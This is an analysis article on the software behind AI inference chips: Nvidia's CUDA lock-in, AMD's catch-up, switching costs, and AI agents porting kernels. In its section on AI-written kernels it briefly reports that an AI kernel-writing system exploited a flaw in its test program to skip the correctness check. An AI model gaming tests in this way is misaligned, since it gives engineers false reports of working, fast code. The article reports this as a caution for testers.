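SemiAnalysis argues for staying with GPUs in its discussion of the TileRT software. Xiaomi and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, sell fast versions of their models by running TileRT on some of the GPUs they already use. If demand for fast answers falls, they can return those GPUs to ordinary work by changing a setting, whereas the owner of dedicated fast chips has to find another use for them. According to DataCenterNews, Nvidia similarly argues that software keeps lowering the cost of inference after a customer has installed the hardware.

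TileRT also shows how much throughput and flexibility this kind of software gives up for speed. In August's test, it used an eight-GPU server to handle one request at a time. A GB300 system serving 12 requests gave each user less than half the speed but produced 50% more tokens per GPU. TileRT also supported only a few models, because its developers have to plan the whole decode step around each one and redo much of that work if the attention method changes. Specialised chips have the same weakness. Software can approach a GPU's bandwidth limit but can't raise it, so SemiAnalysis still expects Cerebras and Groq to remain the fastest.

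The opposing view is that software and hardware gains multiply. If new software doubles every chip's output, and a new chip has twice the bandwidth of an old one, using both quadruples output. This is right for smaller models and, roughly, for 4-bit weights on chips that support them. A new chip may even gain more from software than an old one, because its first programs are usually poor. Jalapeño's rapid early gains are an example.

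The gains from specialised hardware and better software don't multiply when both remove the same waste. Jalapeño's hardware and TileRT's software both reduce the delays of starting kernels and moving data. When serving DeepSeek R1 to one user, Jalapeño was 4.1 times as fast as a GB300 running conventional software. On GLM-5, TileRT was 1.9 times as fast as the best conventional result. If similar software sped up the GB300 by as much on DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño's lead would fall to about 2.2 times, not far above its 1.9-fold advantage in bandwidth. A buyer can expect the part of a lead that comes from bandwidth to last until the next generation of GPUs, but a software update could remove the part that comes from better kernels.

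## Why is it hard to leave Nvidia's software?

Software that speeds up inference usually reaches Nvidia's GPUs first, because more engineers write for them than for any rival. A customer who leaves Nvidia therefore usually waits longer for these improvements, and also has to replace code at several levels. AMD is the best test of how much this matters, because its MI355X GPU works much like Nvidia's B200. The MI355X has the same memory bandwidth and 1.5 times the memory, so a large gap in performance between them probably comes from software.

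### One multiplication, layer by layer

Suppose a server splits a model across eight GPUs and has to multiply one token's list of numbers by a matrix of weights. The model's code contains a line such as `y = x @ w`, written in PyTorch, the most widely used framework for neural networks. The line doesn't mention any chip, so PyTorch checks which device holds the numbers and calls the version of multiplication for that device. This makes the model's PyTorch code the most portable layer of the software. AMD's build of PyTorch keeps "cuda" as the name of the device, so most model code runs on AMD's GPUs unchanged.

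In production, a serving engine runs this code and chooses a program for each operation. The serving engines vLLM and SGLang run on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs, but some of their features work on only one company's GPUs. For example, decode context parallelism divides a long conversation's cache among several GPUs, which read their parts at the same time. Quilici and colleagues report that in August 2026, vLLM didn't support this with any of its attention programs for AMD.

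The engine passes the multiplication to a library of ready-made programs, which is tied more closely to Nvidia. FlashInfer, a popular library for attention, works only with CUDA. LMCache, a program that stores KV caches outside the GPU, relied on FlashInfer for one feature, so engineers had to rewrite three kernels before that feature would run on AMD's GPUs.

The library then starts a kernel, which does the multiplication. Programmers can write kernels in CUDA's version of C++, in AMD's HIP, which closely imitates it, or in Triton, a language whose compiler can produce code for either company's GPUs. It is fairly easy to get a kernel working on another GPU but much harder to make it fast, because the best way to divide a matrix depends on the chip's instructions and the sizes of its on-chip memories. For instance, Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's MI355X runs them in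 groups of 64.

Differences in number formats can also cause errors. AMD's older MI300X has its own 8-bit floating-point format. When the model MiniMax M3 came out, vLLM read cached keys and values on that chip as if they were in the usual format, so it got the wrong numbers. Model weights can also come in a format that suits one company's chips. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, uses smaller blocks than MXFP4, with a scale factor for every 16 weights. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, say that NVFP4 is fast becoming the default for 4-bit models, but the arithmetic units in AMD's MI355X support only MXFP4.

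Each of the eight GPUs now has part of the answer, and a communication library combines the parts. Nvidia's is NCCL, and AMD maintains an adapted copy. In 2025, Shan and colleagues' firm asked Nvidia whether it would help AMD adjust to a redesign of NCCL, and Nvidia refused. Nvidia has been more open with NIXL, which moves KV caches between prefill and decode GPUs. In June 2026, NIXL's maintainers accepted AMD's code, so AMD no longer needs a separate version.

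The bottom layer, made up of the runtime and driver, reserves memory, copies data and starts kernels. Customers don't have to port this layer, because each chip maker supplies its own, as AMD does in its ROCm platform. But the replacement needs to have every function the layers above rely on.

| Layer | Nvidia only | AMD only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | | | PyTorch |
| Serving engine | TensorRT-LLM | ATOM | vLLM, SGLang |
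| Libraries | cuBLAS, FlashInfer | hipBLASLt, AITER | |
| Kernel language | CUDA C++ | | HIP, Triton |
| Communication | NCCL | RCCL, MoRI | NIXL |
| Runtime and driver | CUDA | ROCm | |

### What the CUDA licence forbids

CUDA is free to download, but NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026) lets developers use the toolkit to write applications "only for use in systems with NVIDIA GPUs". It also forbids them from reverse engineering the toolkit's output to translate it for other companies' hardware.

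That clause matters for translation layers such as ZLUDA. Nvidia's compiler turns source code into instructions for Nvidia's GPUs, and many software companies distribute only the compiled version. A translation layer converts those instructions for another GPU, so the user doesn't need the source code. Tom's Hardware reports that a software engineer noticed the clause in the files that come with CUDA 11.6 and later. The files for versions 11.4 and 11.5 don't have it. The outlet thought Nvidia was aiming at ZLUDA and some Chinese GPU makers.

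Nvidia's licence leaves developers the rights to their own applications, and its translation clause doesn't mention source code, so the clause doesn't seem to stop a company from rewriting its own kernels in HIP or Triton. The clause mainly affects people who depend on programs whose source code they don't have. It does much less to keep language models on Nvidia's GPUs, because vLLM, SGLang and many of their kernels are open source.

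### The economics of staying

*Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (Paul Klemperer, 1987) distinguishes three kinds of switching cost: the cost of making the change, the cost of learning to use the new product, and costs that sellers create on purpose, for instance through contracts. Nvidia's customers face all three, because to leave they would have to rewrite kernels, retrain engineers and do without translated programs.

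Switching costs let a seller charge more. If leaving would cost a customer $10 million, Nvidia can charge that customer up to $10 million more than an equally good rival does. In *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer describe a common pattern in which sellers offer bargains to win customers, then raise prices once they are tied in. Nvidia has given CUDA away since 2007, even to owners of cheap gaming cards, and now earns high margins on data centre GPUs.

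A rival has to offer a bargain of its own to win those customers over, and AMD's is unusually large. Shan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Meta could get back about 105% of what they pay for AMD systems in AMD shares, if they buy enough systems and the share price reaches $600.

A customer's choice also depends on what other customers do. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro, in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), studied products that become more valuable as more people buy them, sometimes only because a larger market attracts more software. Buyers have to guess which product others will choose, and a shared guess can be self-fulfilling. If engineers expect most inference to run on Nvidia's GPUs, they write kernels for those GPUs first, which gives buyers a reason to choose Nvidia.

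Katz and Shapiro also found that companies with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, while companies with small ones favour it. Nvidia's translation clause, its refusal to help with NCCL, and AMD's imitation of CUDA all fit this pattern. Nvidia's acceptance of AMD's code in NIXL is an exception.

W. Brian Arthur showed how a lead can become permanent in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Suppose half of all buyers value platform A at 10 and platform B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. They arrive in random order, and every earlier buyer adds 0.1 to the value of the platform he or she chose. A buyer who prefers B will still choose A if:

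8 + 0.1 × (users of A) > 10 + 0.1 × (users of B)

Once A is more than 20 users ahead, everyone chooses A, and its lead keeps growing. Arthur proved that one platform or the other eventually gets such a lead, and that early chance events can decide which, so the better platform may lose. But in this basic model, buyers don't look ahead, and no company owns a platform and can cut its price to attract them, as AMD can.

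### The keyboard dispute

Economists disagree about whether inferior standards survive in this way. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David argued that they do. Typists learnt the QWERTY keyboard because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew them. August Dvorak designed a rival layout in the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments in which typists retrained on Dvorak's layout gained enough speed to recover the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

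In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found serious flaws in the Navy study and evidence that Dvorak himself had been involved in it. In a 1956 government test, typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak's layout as they had on QWERTY. After that they improved more slowly than typists who practised on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that the owner of a much better standard can make money by helping people switch to it, so a large and obvious loss from keeping the old one shouldn't last. AMD's share offer is an attempt to make money by helping customers switch.

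Staying with Nvidia is the right choice for a buyer if another chip would save less than the cost of moving. How Nvidia got its lead matters little to that decision. David's and Arthur's worry applies when customers would save money if they all moved, but each waits for the others to pay for the software.

GPU software also becomes outdated much faster than typing skills, which last for decades. A kernel tuned for one model loses much of its value when customers move to a model with a different form of attention. Nvidia's engineers therefore have to rebuild part of their lead with each important model release, which helps challengers.

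### Costs that come back

Some costs of moving arise only once. Engineers have to learn the new tools, rewrite the company's own kernels and test the hardware. Other costs come back with every new model, and a customer who keeps some Nvidia GPUs also has to pay for running two platforms. Over *T* years, moving is worthwhile if:

*T* × yearly saving > one-off cost + *T* × (models per year × cost per model + yearly cost of a second platform)

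Suppose a rival chip would save a company $10 million a year, and switching to it has a one-off cost of $12 million. Each year the company also spends $1 million on each of the four models it adopts and $3 million on running a second platform. That leaves a gain of $3 million a year, so the company recovers the one-off cost in four years. If the chip saved only $6 million a year, switching would lose money even with no one-off cost.

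Each model takes engineers' time to adapt, and customers get poor performance until that work is finished. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* reports that SGLang's throughput on that model rose up to 19-fold in three months on the same AMD chip. One of the changes made the step that selects experts 1.3 to 6.3 times as fast, but raised total throughput by only 1.9%. A gain as large as 19-fold therefore takes many separate changes.

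The wait can be worth it. Within about three months of the Chinese model GLM-5's release, SemiAnalysis found that AMD's MI355X could serve it for $0.22 per million tokens at 18 tokens a second per user, compared with $0.30 for Nvidia's B200. The B200 was still cheaper above about 90 tokens a second per user.

Nvidia's GPUs need new kernels for each model too, but Nvidia and the developers of vLLM and SGLang write and publish most of them, so customers have few to write themselves. A customer on a less popular chip may have to write the kernels or wait for someone else to do it. AI may reduce this work. In *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, Downing (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its model cut onboarding time from up to 12 months to about three days.

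Anyone who runs two platforms has to test everything on both. The vLLM project runs automatic tests on each proposed change, and some of them block the change if they fail. AMD wanted its blocking tests to cover at least 90% of what Nvidia's cover by July 2026, but Shan and colleagues say its managers took GPU clusters away from the team working on the tests. Without such tests, an engineer who improves vLLM for Nvidia's GPUs can unknowingly break it for AMD's.

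Some failures are hard to see in ordinary use. Before March 2026, AMD's MI355X scored above 95% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, when running DeepSeek R1 with separate GPUs for prefill and decode. When engineers also turned on a common way of dividing attention among GPUs, the score fell to almost zero. AMD has fixed this, but another fault remained in July. One configuration scored about 80% with 64 simultaneous requests, compared with about 94% at every other load. A company that switches from Nvidia has to check the answers as well as the speed at each load it expects.

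Software can also take more work to install on AMD's GPUs than on Nvidia's. Until recently, Mooncake, which moves KV caches between machines, had ready-made packages for Nvidia's GPUs but none for AMD's, so AMD's users had to build it from source code. It also had to copy data from an AMD GPU into the host's memory before sending it over the network.

### AMD against Nvidia on coding sessions

AMD's software has improved quickly. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, had acknowledged many gaps in ROCm, the company's GPU software. Shan and colleagues recall that their firm once thought AMD had no chance of catching up with Nvidia. By July 2026 they saw "a great chance of success" if AMD could build its new racks fast enough and give its own engineers more GPUs.

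Tests with short prompts suggest the gap is already small. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026), a study made in partnership with AMD, puts the MI355X about 30% ahead of the B200 on gpt-oss and 27% ahead on a smaller Qwen model. The B200 led on Kimi K2.6 except at high load.

The August results from AgentX, which replays recorded coding sessions, were much more uneven.

| Model | Software | Operating point | Result |
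|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | SGLang on both | 150 tokens/s per user | AMD's cost per token up to 5 times Nvidia's |
| Qwen3.5 | SGLang on both | 90 tokens/s per user | Nvidia's performance more than 20 times AMD's |
| GLM 5.3 | ATOM on the MI355X, SGLang or TensorRT-LLM on the GB300 | Parts of the range, on an experimental measure of response time | AMD ahead per dollar |
| Kimi K3 | ATOM on the MI355X, vLLM on the GB300 | Whole answers in 40 to 60 seconds | AMD ahead per dollar |

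In the first comparison, AMD's software left most of its GPUs' capacity unused. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* says that Nvidia would still have been cheaper per token if AMD had given its GPUs away. With a fivefold gap, this is true as long as power, hosting and other running costs make up more than a fifth of the total cost of an AMD system.

The Qwen3.5 result came after AMD had achieved a 19-fold improvement on the same model, using single prompts of about 8,000 tokens. Much of that gain evidently didn't carry over to long sessions. Quilici and colleagues see the same problem with MiniMax M3, which they blame on AMD's managers rewarding engineers only for results on short prompts.

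The cost gap between AMD and Nvidia on GLM 5.3 closed within weeks. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5.3 on MI355X*, based on tests from 19 September to 7 October, lists a cost of $0.049 per million tokens for AMD's MI355X, running SGLang at 150 tokens a second per user. A SemiAnalysis dashboard lists $0.052 for the MI355X and $0.061 for Nvidia's B300 at 145 tokens a second. The B300 produces 27% more tokens per chip but costs about 50% more per hour. The dashboard doesn't show which engine each chip used, so this may not be the same comparison as in August. If Nvidia's cost in August was also about six cents, AMD's was up to 30 cents and has since fallen by as much as about sixfold on the same hardware.

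Nvidia keeps an advantage where electricity is scarce, because the B300 produces 40% more tokens per megawatt at that speed. Its larger GB300 system is 16% cheaper than the MI355X at 130 tokens a second per user, but the MI355X is 20% cheaper at 224. SemiAnalysis warns that such costs aren't directly comparable when a system uses separate GPUs for prefill and decode.

### Why laboratories avoid AMD's fastest engine

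ATOM often gets the best performance from AMD's GPUs, but most AI laboratories don't want to use it. The only production user Quilici and colleagues mention is a small advertising unit at Alibaba. The team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models doesn't use ATOM.

AMD's engineers designed ATOM for single prompts. In July, Shan and colleagues reported that it couldn't move old KV caches to ordinary memory or to disk, spread a model's experts over many GPUs, or recognise tool calls, which coding agents make all the time. By late August, AMD had added support for moving caches to ordinary memory.

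A laboratory that adopted ATOM would have to maintain a separate engine for its Nvidia GPUs, and would depend on AMD's software instead of Nvidia's. In both articles, SemiAnalysis therefore urges AMD to put ATOM's improvements into vLLM and SGLang. ATOM's results show what the hardware can do, but until AMD does so, the vLLM and SGLang results are a better guide to what most customers will get.

### One missing function

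Some of AMD's trouble with long sessions came from one missing function. To move an older cache to the host's memory, an engine has to copy many small blocks scattered across the GPU's memory. If each block holds 64 tokens of one layer, an 88,000-token session in an 80-layer model has 110,000 blocks.

An engine can copy the blocks one at a time, but each copy takes a little time to start. If each took 5 microseconds to start, starting 110,000 copies would take 0.55 seconds. A batched copy function avoids most of this delay because the engine passes the whole list in one call. AMD's version, `hipMemcpyBatchAsync`, didn't exist until ROCm 7.14. On earlier ROCm versions, vLLM's built-in method had to copy the blocks one at a time.

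In the AgentX results for MiniMax M3, all of Nvidia's best configurations with more than 20 sessions running moved caches to the host's memory, while none of AMD's did. AMD's GPUs would have to reprocess text whenever its cache no longer fitted in their memory. A customer could hardly have added this function alone, since it belongs to AMD's runtime, but once AMD had added it, every engine could use it.

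### Nvidia's older GPUs have the same problem

Nvidia's software advantage seems to depend more on kernels tuned for particular models and GPUs than on CUDA itself. Nvidia's older Hopper GPUs run CUDA and have been in data centres since 2022, but SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reports that they struggle to serve Kimi K3 at all. They need kernels tuned for that model and for splitting it across 32 GPUs, and nobody has written them. Nvidia and vLLM's developers have been working on newer GPUs.

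Hopper's hardware also limits its performance, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of software. At 4.25 bits per weight, Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, but eight H200s, the Hopper GPUs with the most memory, have only 1.1 terabytes in total. Hopper also has no units for 4-bit floating-point arithmetic. SemiAnalysis accepts that the model's size is part of the problem but considers the lack of engineering work more important. It points out that Hopper served DeepSeek R1 well for years, after extensive engineering work on that model.

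Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis's founder, went further, telling Sequoia Capital that the "so-called CUDA moat" was never really about CUDA. The Hopper case supports the weaker claim that CUDA isn't enough. Engineers still spend their time on the chips they expect most people to use to run the next model. This is the effect of expectations that Katz and Shapiro described, and it can hurt Nvidia's own older products as well as AMD.

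Shan and colleagues estimate that AMD's engineers have less than a tenth as many GPUs for stable, long-term development as Nvidia's engineers do. The shortage matters more now that each engineer can run dozens of AI agents, which all need GPUs to test their code.

Customers who have already moved to AMD will need another set of kernels to get good performance from its next GPU, the MI455X. It has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X and runs threads in groups of 32. Nvidia's Rubin, by contrast, has an instruction set very similar to Blackwell's, so engineers can reuse many of their kernels. In July, PyTorch still lacked some of the most important kernels for the MI455X, and no engine could yet spread a model's experts across many of the chips.

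## What does moving to another chip cost today?

Anthropic estimates that until recently a team of engineers needed 6 to 12 months to get a large model running on a new kind of chip. In November 2026 the company told investors that its model Claude Mythos Preview had done part of that work for AMD's MI355X in about three days. How much a buyer can save by using AI depends on which parts of a port it can do and how much of the old code runs on the new chip without changes.

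### What a port involves

Engineers first run the model on the new chip to find out which operations the chip's software lacks. When the program reaches a missing operation, it either stops or falls back on slow general-purpose code. The engineers then write kernels for the operations that take the most time. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, AMD's *Kimi K2.5 / K2.6 / K2.7-Code in MXFP4 Set a New Benchmark* (2026) lists these operations as attention, the experts' matrix multiplications and the step in which GPUs combine their partial results. AMD also had to tune the scheduler that balances prefill against decode.

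Correct kernels for different chips can give slightly different numbers, which makes them hard to check. A chip rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. Adding 1 to 256 therefore rounds back to 256, and so does adding another 1. Adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. Chips usually keep running totals in 32 bits, which makes these differences much smaller but doesn't remove them. Engineers therefore have to decide how large a difference to accept, and their tests will miss any fault that causes a smaller one.

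A large model also has to run on many chips at once, so engineers need to divide its weights and caches among the chips and make communication between them fast. Shan and colleagues watched the team behind OpenAI's Jalapeño chip scale from 8 chips to 32 in eight days.

The first working port of a model is usually far from the fastest. After AMD got 4-bit weights working for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the MI355X, peak throughput per GPU rose more than fourfold in 19 days, according to SemiAnalysis. Once the model is in service, engineers have to keep checking its answers, and they repeat much of the porting work for each new model.

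### Code that runs on several chips

Sharing more code between chips can cut these costs. Triton allows this for kernels. A programmer describes what to do with each block of a matrix, and the compiler divides the work among a chip's threads.

OpenAI's newer language, Gluon, builds on Triton but lets the programmer make some of the decisions that Triton leaves to its compiler, such as which register of which group of threads holds row 6, column 7 of a matrix. This can make a kernel faster, but the best choice differs from chip to chip. A programmer who moves from Nvidia's GPUs to Jalapeño, which also uses Gluon, keeps the language and its tools but still has to rewrite the fastest kernels.

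Google's XLA compiler works on a whole model instead of one kernel. It has long produced fast code for TPUs, but mainly for models written in JAX, Google's own framework, while most outside developers use PyTorch. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's new link between PyTorch and XLA, which is meant to let developers change a script's device to "tpu" and leave its core logic alone. PyTorch records the model's operations, TorchTPU translates them into XLA's format, and XLA compiles them for the TPU and overlaps the arithmetic with the traffic between chips.

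PyTorch/XLA, an older way to run PyTorch on TPUs, required every chip to run exactly the same program. Ordinary PyTorch code often gives one process a little extra work, such as keeping a log. Developers had to find and remove these differences for PyTorch/XLA, but TorchTPU allows them.

Meta, where PyTorch began, has taken part in the TorchTPU project. Van Greunen, Basile and Ko (2026) presented it jointly for Meta and Google at a PyTorch conference, in *TorchTPU*. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training with AMD's GPUs, reports that Meta runs Nvidia's GPUs, AMD's GPUs and its own MTIA chips to reduce costs and avoid lock-in. *Без CUDA никуда?* (2026), from the Russian outlet ServerNews, reports that Google released TorchTPU as open source in October and that Amazon has announced similar software for Trainium, called TorchNeuron. Meta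 is working with both Google and Amazon.

Serving engines save the most work. vLLM can run PyTorch model definitions on TPUs unchanged. SGLang supports TPUs through JAX, and LMSYS (2026) announced a PyTorch version for later in the year. With TorchTPU, both engines can reuse their existing model code, schedulers and batching (SemiAnalysis, *AI inference glossary*). They still need TPU-specific kernels, but can reuse those Google's engineers have already written.

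This shared code can be competitive, at least at high throughput: Google's Ironwood TPU ran vLLM on TorchTPU in its tests against Nvidia's GPUs.

Some differences between chips hinder any shared layer. XLA normally compiles a program for inputs of fixed sizes, but batch size and conversation length keep changing during inference. The software can recompile for each new size, which takes time, or pad the input to a size it has already compiled for. Eight versions are enough if the available lengths double from 1,024 tokens to 131,072, but a 70,000-token prompt must then be padded to 131,072, which wastes nearly half the slot. In April, Basile and colleagues were still working on a better solution. They also advise developers to use attention heads of 128 or 256 numbers, which suit TPUs better than heads of 64. A company can follow this advice when it trains a new model, but not when it serves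 an existing open model.

### AI that writes the kernels

The other way to cut costs is to have AI write the code that is specific to each chip. Early tests were discouraging. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave language models 250 PyTorch tasks, and the best models produced a correct kernel that matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of them.

AI systems have also passed such tests with incorrect kernels. In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times from its kernel-writing system, but it soon admitted that in some cases the system had exploited a flaw in the test program to skip the correctness check. A kernel can also pass by returning data left in memory that happens to be the right answer, or by handling only the input sizes that the test uses. Engineers therefore need to test kernels on fresh inputs of many sizes and treat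 very large speed-ups as a possible sign of a broken test.

Newer AI systems do more of an engineer's job. AMD's *GEAK V3* describes an agent that plans the task, finds the tests in a code repository and edits kernels that span several files. AMD reports faster kernels in three programming languages.

Jalapeño was a harder case because the chip was new and OpenAI's team started with no software for it. Shan and colleagues say the team writes its kernels almost like assembly code, in which the programmer controls every step, and that some run to about 3,000 lines. People guided the AI closely at first, but an internal version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, later did much more by itself. OpenAI had no kernel for DeepSeek's compressed attention until it ran the InferenceX benchmark, and Codex wrote one without help from the company's kernel engineers. The team also has a simulator that predicts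 a program's speed to within 5%, so it can test ideas before using a real chip.

OpenAI used Codex to get three open models running at high performance on Jalapeño within two months, though it hadn't originally planned to run them there. On selected attention and expert blocks of gpt-oss, the AI's code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the human experts' code. The speedup for the whole model is smaller. If those blocks take 60% of the running time, the model runs 1.25 to 1.36 times as fast.

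OpenAI designed its Jalapeño chip to be easy for AI to program, with local data and predictable synchronisation. The chip's caches make good kernels harder to plan, but Shan and colleagues think OpenAI could accept this because Codex can do the tedious search for the best timing of data transfers. They argue that if Jalapeño succeeds, chip makers will have less need for the perfect universal compiler that many have pursued. However, OpenAI still needs new kernels for each new family of models.

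Chris Lattner, whose startup Modular sells software that runs on many kinds of chip, calls the excitement about such agents "very overblown" in The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it*. He says writing code is a small part of the work compared with tuning it for production, and that agents have few public examples of chip software to learn from. Jalapeño is strong evidence against his point about examples, because there were no public ones for that chip, although OpenAI could give Codex its own engineers' code and full hardware details. His point about tuning is a better objection to a claim in the same article by Jeremy Nixon, founder of the startup Infinity. Nixon says his team used agents to rebuild CUDA-like software for d-Matrix's chips in about ten hours, but the article doesn't report how fast or reliable the software was.

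### What Anthropic's three days cover

Anthropic gave the three-day figure in its pre-IPO presentation to investors. According to 新浪网's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026), a Chinese report on the presentation, Claude ported or wrote almost all the kernel code with little human help, and the result reached a usable speed. A footnote in the presentation limits the claim to prompt processing (prefill) for one Anthropic model on the MI355X, so the three days don't cover decode, full tuning or getting the system ready for customers.

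Prefill is probably easier to port, because it is mostly large matrix multiplications, for which AMD already publishes fast kernels. Decode depends more on low latency and good cache handling, which has been a weakness of AMD's software. The 6 to 12 months appear to cover adding a whole new platform, which typically takes dozens of engineers, so dividing one figure by the other would exaggerate the gain.

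Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, described what may be the same work at an AMD event in July. 李 reports in *一周末打通AMD全套适配* that one engineer set Claude to work on a single AMD rack and left it running over the weekend. By Monday, a graph showed that the speed of a leading Anthropic model had kept rising all weekend. Brown said the team had expected a big project.

Both companies have an interest in this story. AMD has committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which plans to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's next generation of GPUs from the first half of 2027. But the size of that planned deployment suggests that Anthropic expects its software to work on AMD's GPUs. The new GPUs have a different instruction set from the MI355X, so Anthropic will have to redo much of the port. How long it takes to get both prefill and decode into service on the new GPUs will be a better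 measure of how much work AI saves.

AMD may gain more from coding agents than other chip makers do. Shan and colleagues point out that AMD's compiler and most of its kernels are open source, so agents can read and change them.

### Serving one model on several kinds of chip

Few large customers leave Nvidia completely, so most that switch end up running two or more platforms. Anthropic was serving Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips when three faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains the faults.

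The fault that affected the most requests doesn't seem to have depended on the kind of chip. A routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer contexts. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and, after a routine change to load balancing, 16% in the worst hour.

The other two faults occurred on TPUs. A wrong setting on some servers gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a few English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic found the cause and reversed the setting after eight days.

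The remaining fault involved the XLA compiler. To choose the next token, the software keeps the most likely candidates and drops the rest. Claude's probabilities were in bfloat16, but XLA ran some steps in 32 bits because TPUs handle that format faster. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.3010, which bfloat16 rounds to about 0.3008. If one step sets the cut-off at 0.3010 and another compares the rounded number with it, the software drops that token. Anthropic's software sometimes dropped the most likely token in a similar way, because different steps gave different results for which token was most likely.

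Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. Its engineers removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause. The removal exposed another error in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes, the method returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

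This happened on a mature chip with a compiler that Google had used for years, so a newer chip could well have more such faults. Running several platforms also made the faults harder to find, because each fault's symptoms and frequency varied by platform. Anthropic said its own tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Small faults are also hard to detect statistically. Suppose a fault lowers a model's score from 90% to 89.6%. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about one point. Engineers would need about 22,500 questions for that 0.4-point drop to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

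InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that any change to the infrastructure also needs checking on every platform and configuration. Five models with four configurations each make 20 combinations on one platform and 60 on three. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether the flexibility of several platforms was worth the harm to development speed and to customers. Anthropic evidently thinks so, since it is now adding AMD's GPUs.

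AI can therefore greatly reduce the cost of switching without eliminating it. The table uses the earlier example, in which a company moves part of its work to a rival chip and adopts four new models a year. It assumes that AI cuts the cost of the initial move and of each new model by 80%, but doesn't reduce the cost of running a second platform.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One-off cost of moving | $12 million | $2.4 million |
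| New models, per year | $4 million | $0.8 million |
| Second platform, per year | $3 million | $3 million |
| Time to recover the one-off cost, if the chip saves $10 million a year | 4 years | 5 months |
| The same, if the chip saves $6 million a year | Never | 13 months |

With AI, the yearly cost falls from $7 million to $3.8 million, and the second platform accounts for almost four-fifths of that. If the rival chip is 30% cheaper to use, a company loses money by moving if its inference bill is below about $13 million a year. Before AI, the break-even bill was about $23 million.

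### Can Nvidia use the same tools to stay ahead?

According to The Next Web, Nvidia replies that it also uses coding agents to develop CUDA faster, and that developers rely on CUDA's libraries more every year.

Suppose Nvidia's engineers need 2 weeks to tune an important new model, a rival's engineers need 12, and such a model comes out every 12 weeks. The rival's customers then have worse software for 10 weeks out of 12. If AI makes both teams ten times as fast, the rival still takes six times as long as Nvidia, but its customers are behind for only one week in 12. The same speedup therefore helps the rival's customers more, as long as important models don't also come out more often. If AI also helped developers release one every two weeks, those customers would be behind half the time.

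Nvidia could also widen the gap by using its agents to make improvements that its rivals haven't begun. Even the fastest GPU software is still well short of the limit set by memory bandwidth, so there is room to improve. The gains available to Nvidia's agents shrink as both companies' software approaches the limits of the hardware.

The lead can change quickly in the meantime. AMD says it was ahead on MiniMax M3 within days of the model's June release, and that Nvidia then "caught up fast".

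Testing may give Nvidia a more lasting advantage. Bing Xu, who sold a chip-software startup to Nvidia, told The Next Web that agents can write a lot of code quickly but that "verification is the biggest bottleneck". Agents also need chips for testing, and AMD's engineers are already short of chips. Giving 20 agents an eight-GPU server each for three days would cost about $23,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, far less than employing a team of engineers for several months. But each test of code that divides a model among 32 GPUs requires four of those servers, and a startup still waiting for its first chips has even fewer to test on than AMD.

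## When have new architectures displaced established ones?

Cheaper porting helps a rival chip only if the chip saves buyers more than the remaining cost of switching. Earlier contests between processor designs give some idea of how large a lead customers needed before they left an established design. Four points are useful for comparing these contests: the size of the gain, what happened to existing programs, who bought the new machines first, and how fast the established ones were improving.

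### Microprocessors against vector supercomputers

The Cray-1 of 1976 was a vector computer, which applies one instruction to a whole list of numbers. It was more than ten times as fast as conventional machines, and for over a decade "supercomputer" meant a vector computer. The number of vector machines installed worldwide rose from 187 in 1986 to 530 in 1992 (Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues, 1999, *The marketplace of high-performance computing*).

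The machines that replaced vector supercomputers contained many cheap microprocessors of the kind used in workstations and, later, PCs. According to SmartCompany, researchers at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center estimate that in the early 1990s it took ten microprocessors to replace one vector processor. Microprocessors displaced vector processors because they were much cheaper. *Supercomputers* (Bell, 2015) credits an early experimental machine, Caltech's Cosmic Cube of 1982, with 50 times the Cray-1's performance per dollar. *Recent trends in the marketplace of high performance computing* (Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues, 2005) puts the advantage at about ten times for the PC clusters of the early 2000s, when running programs whose processors seldom exchange data.

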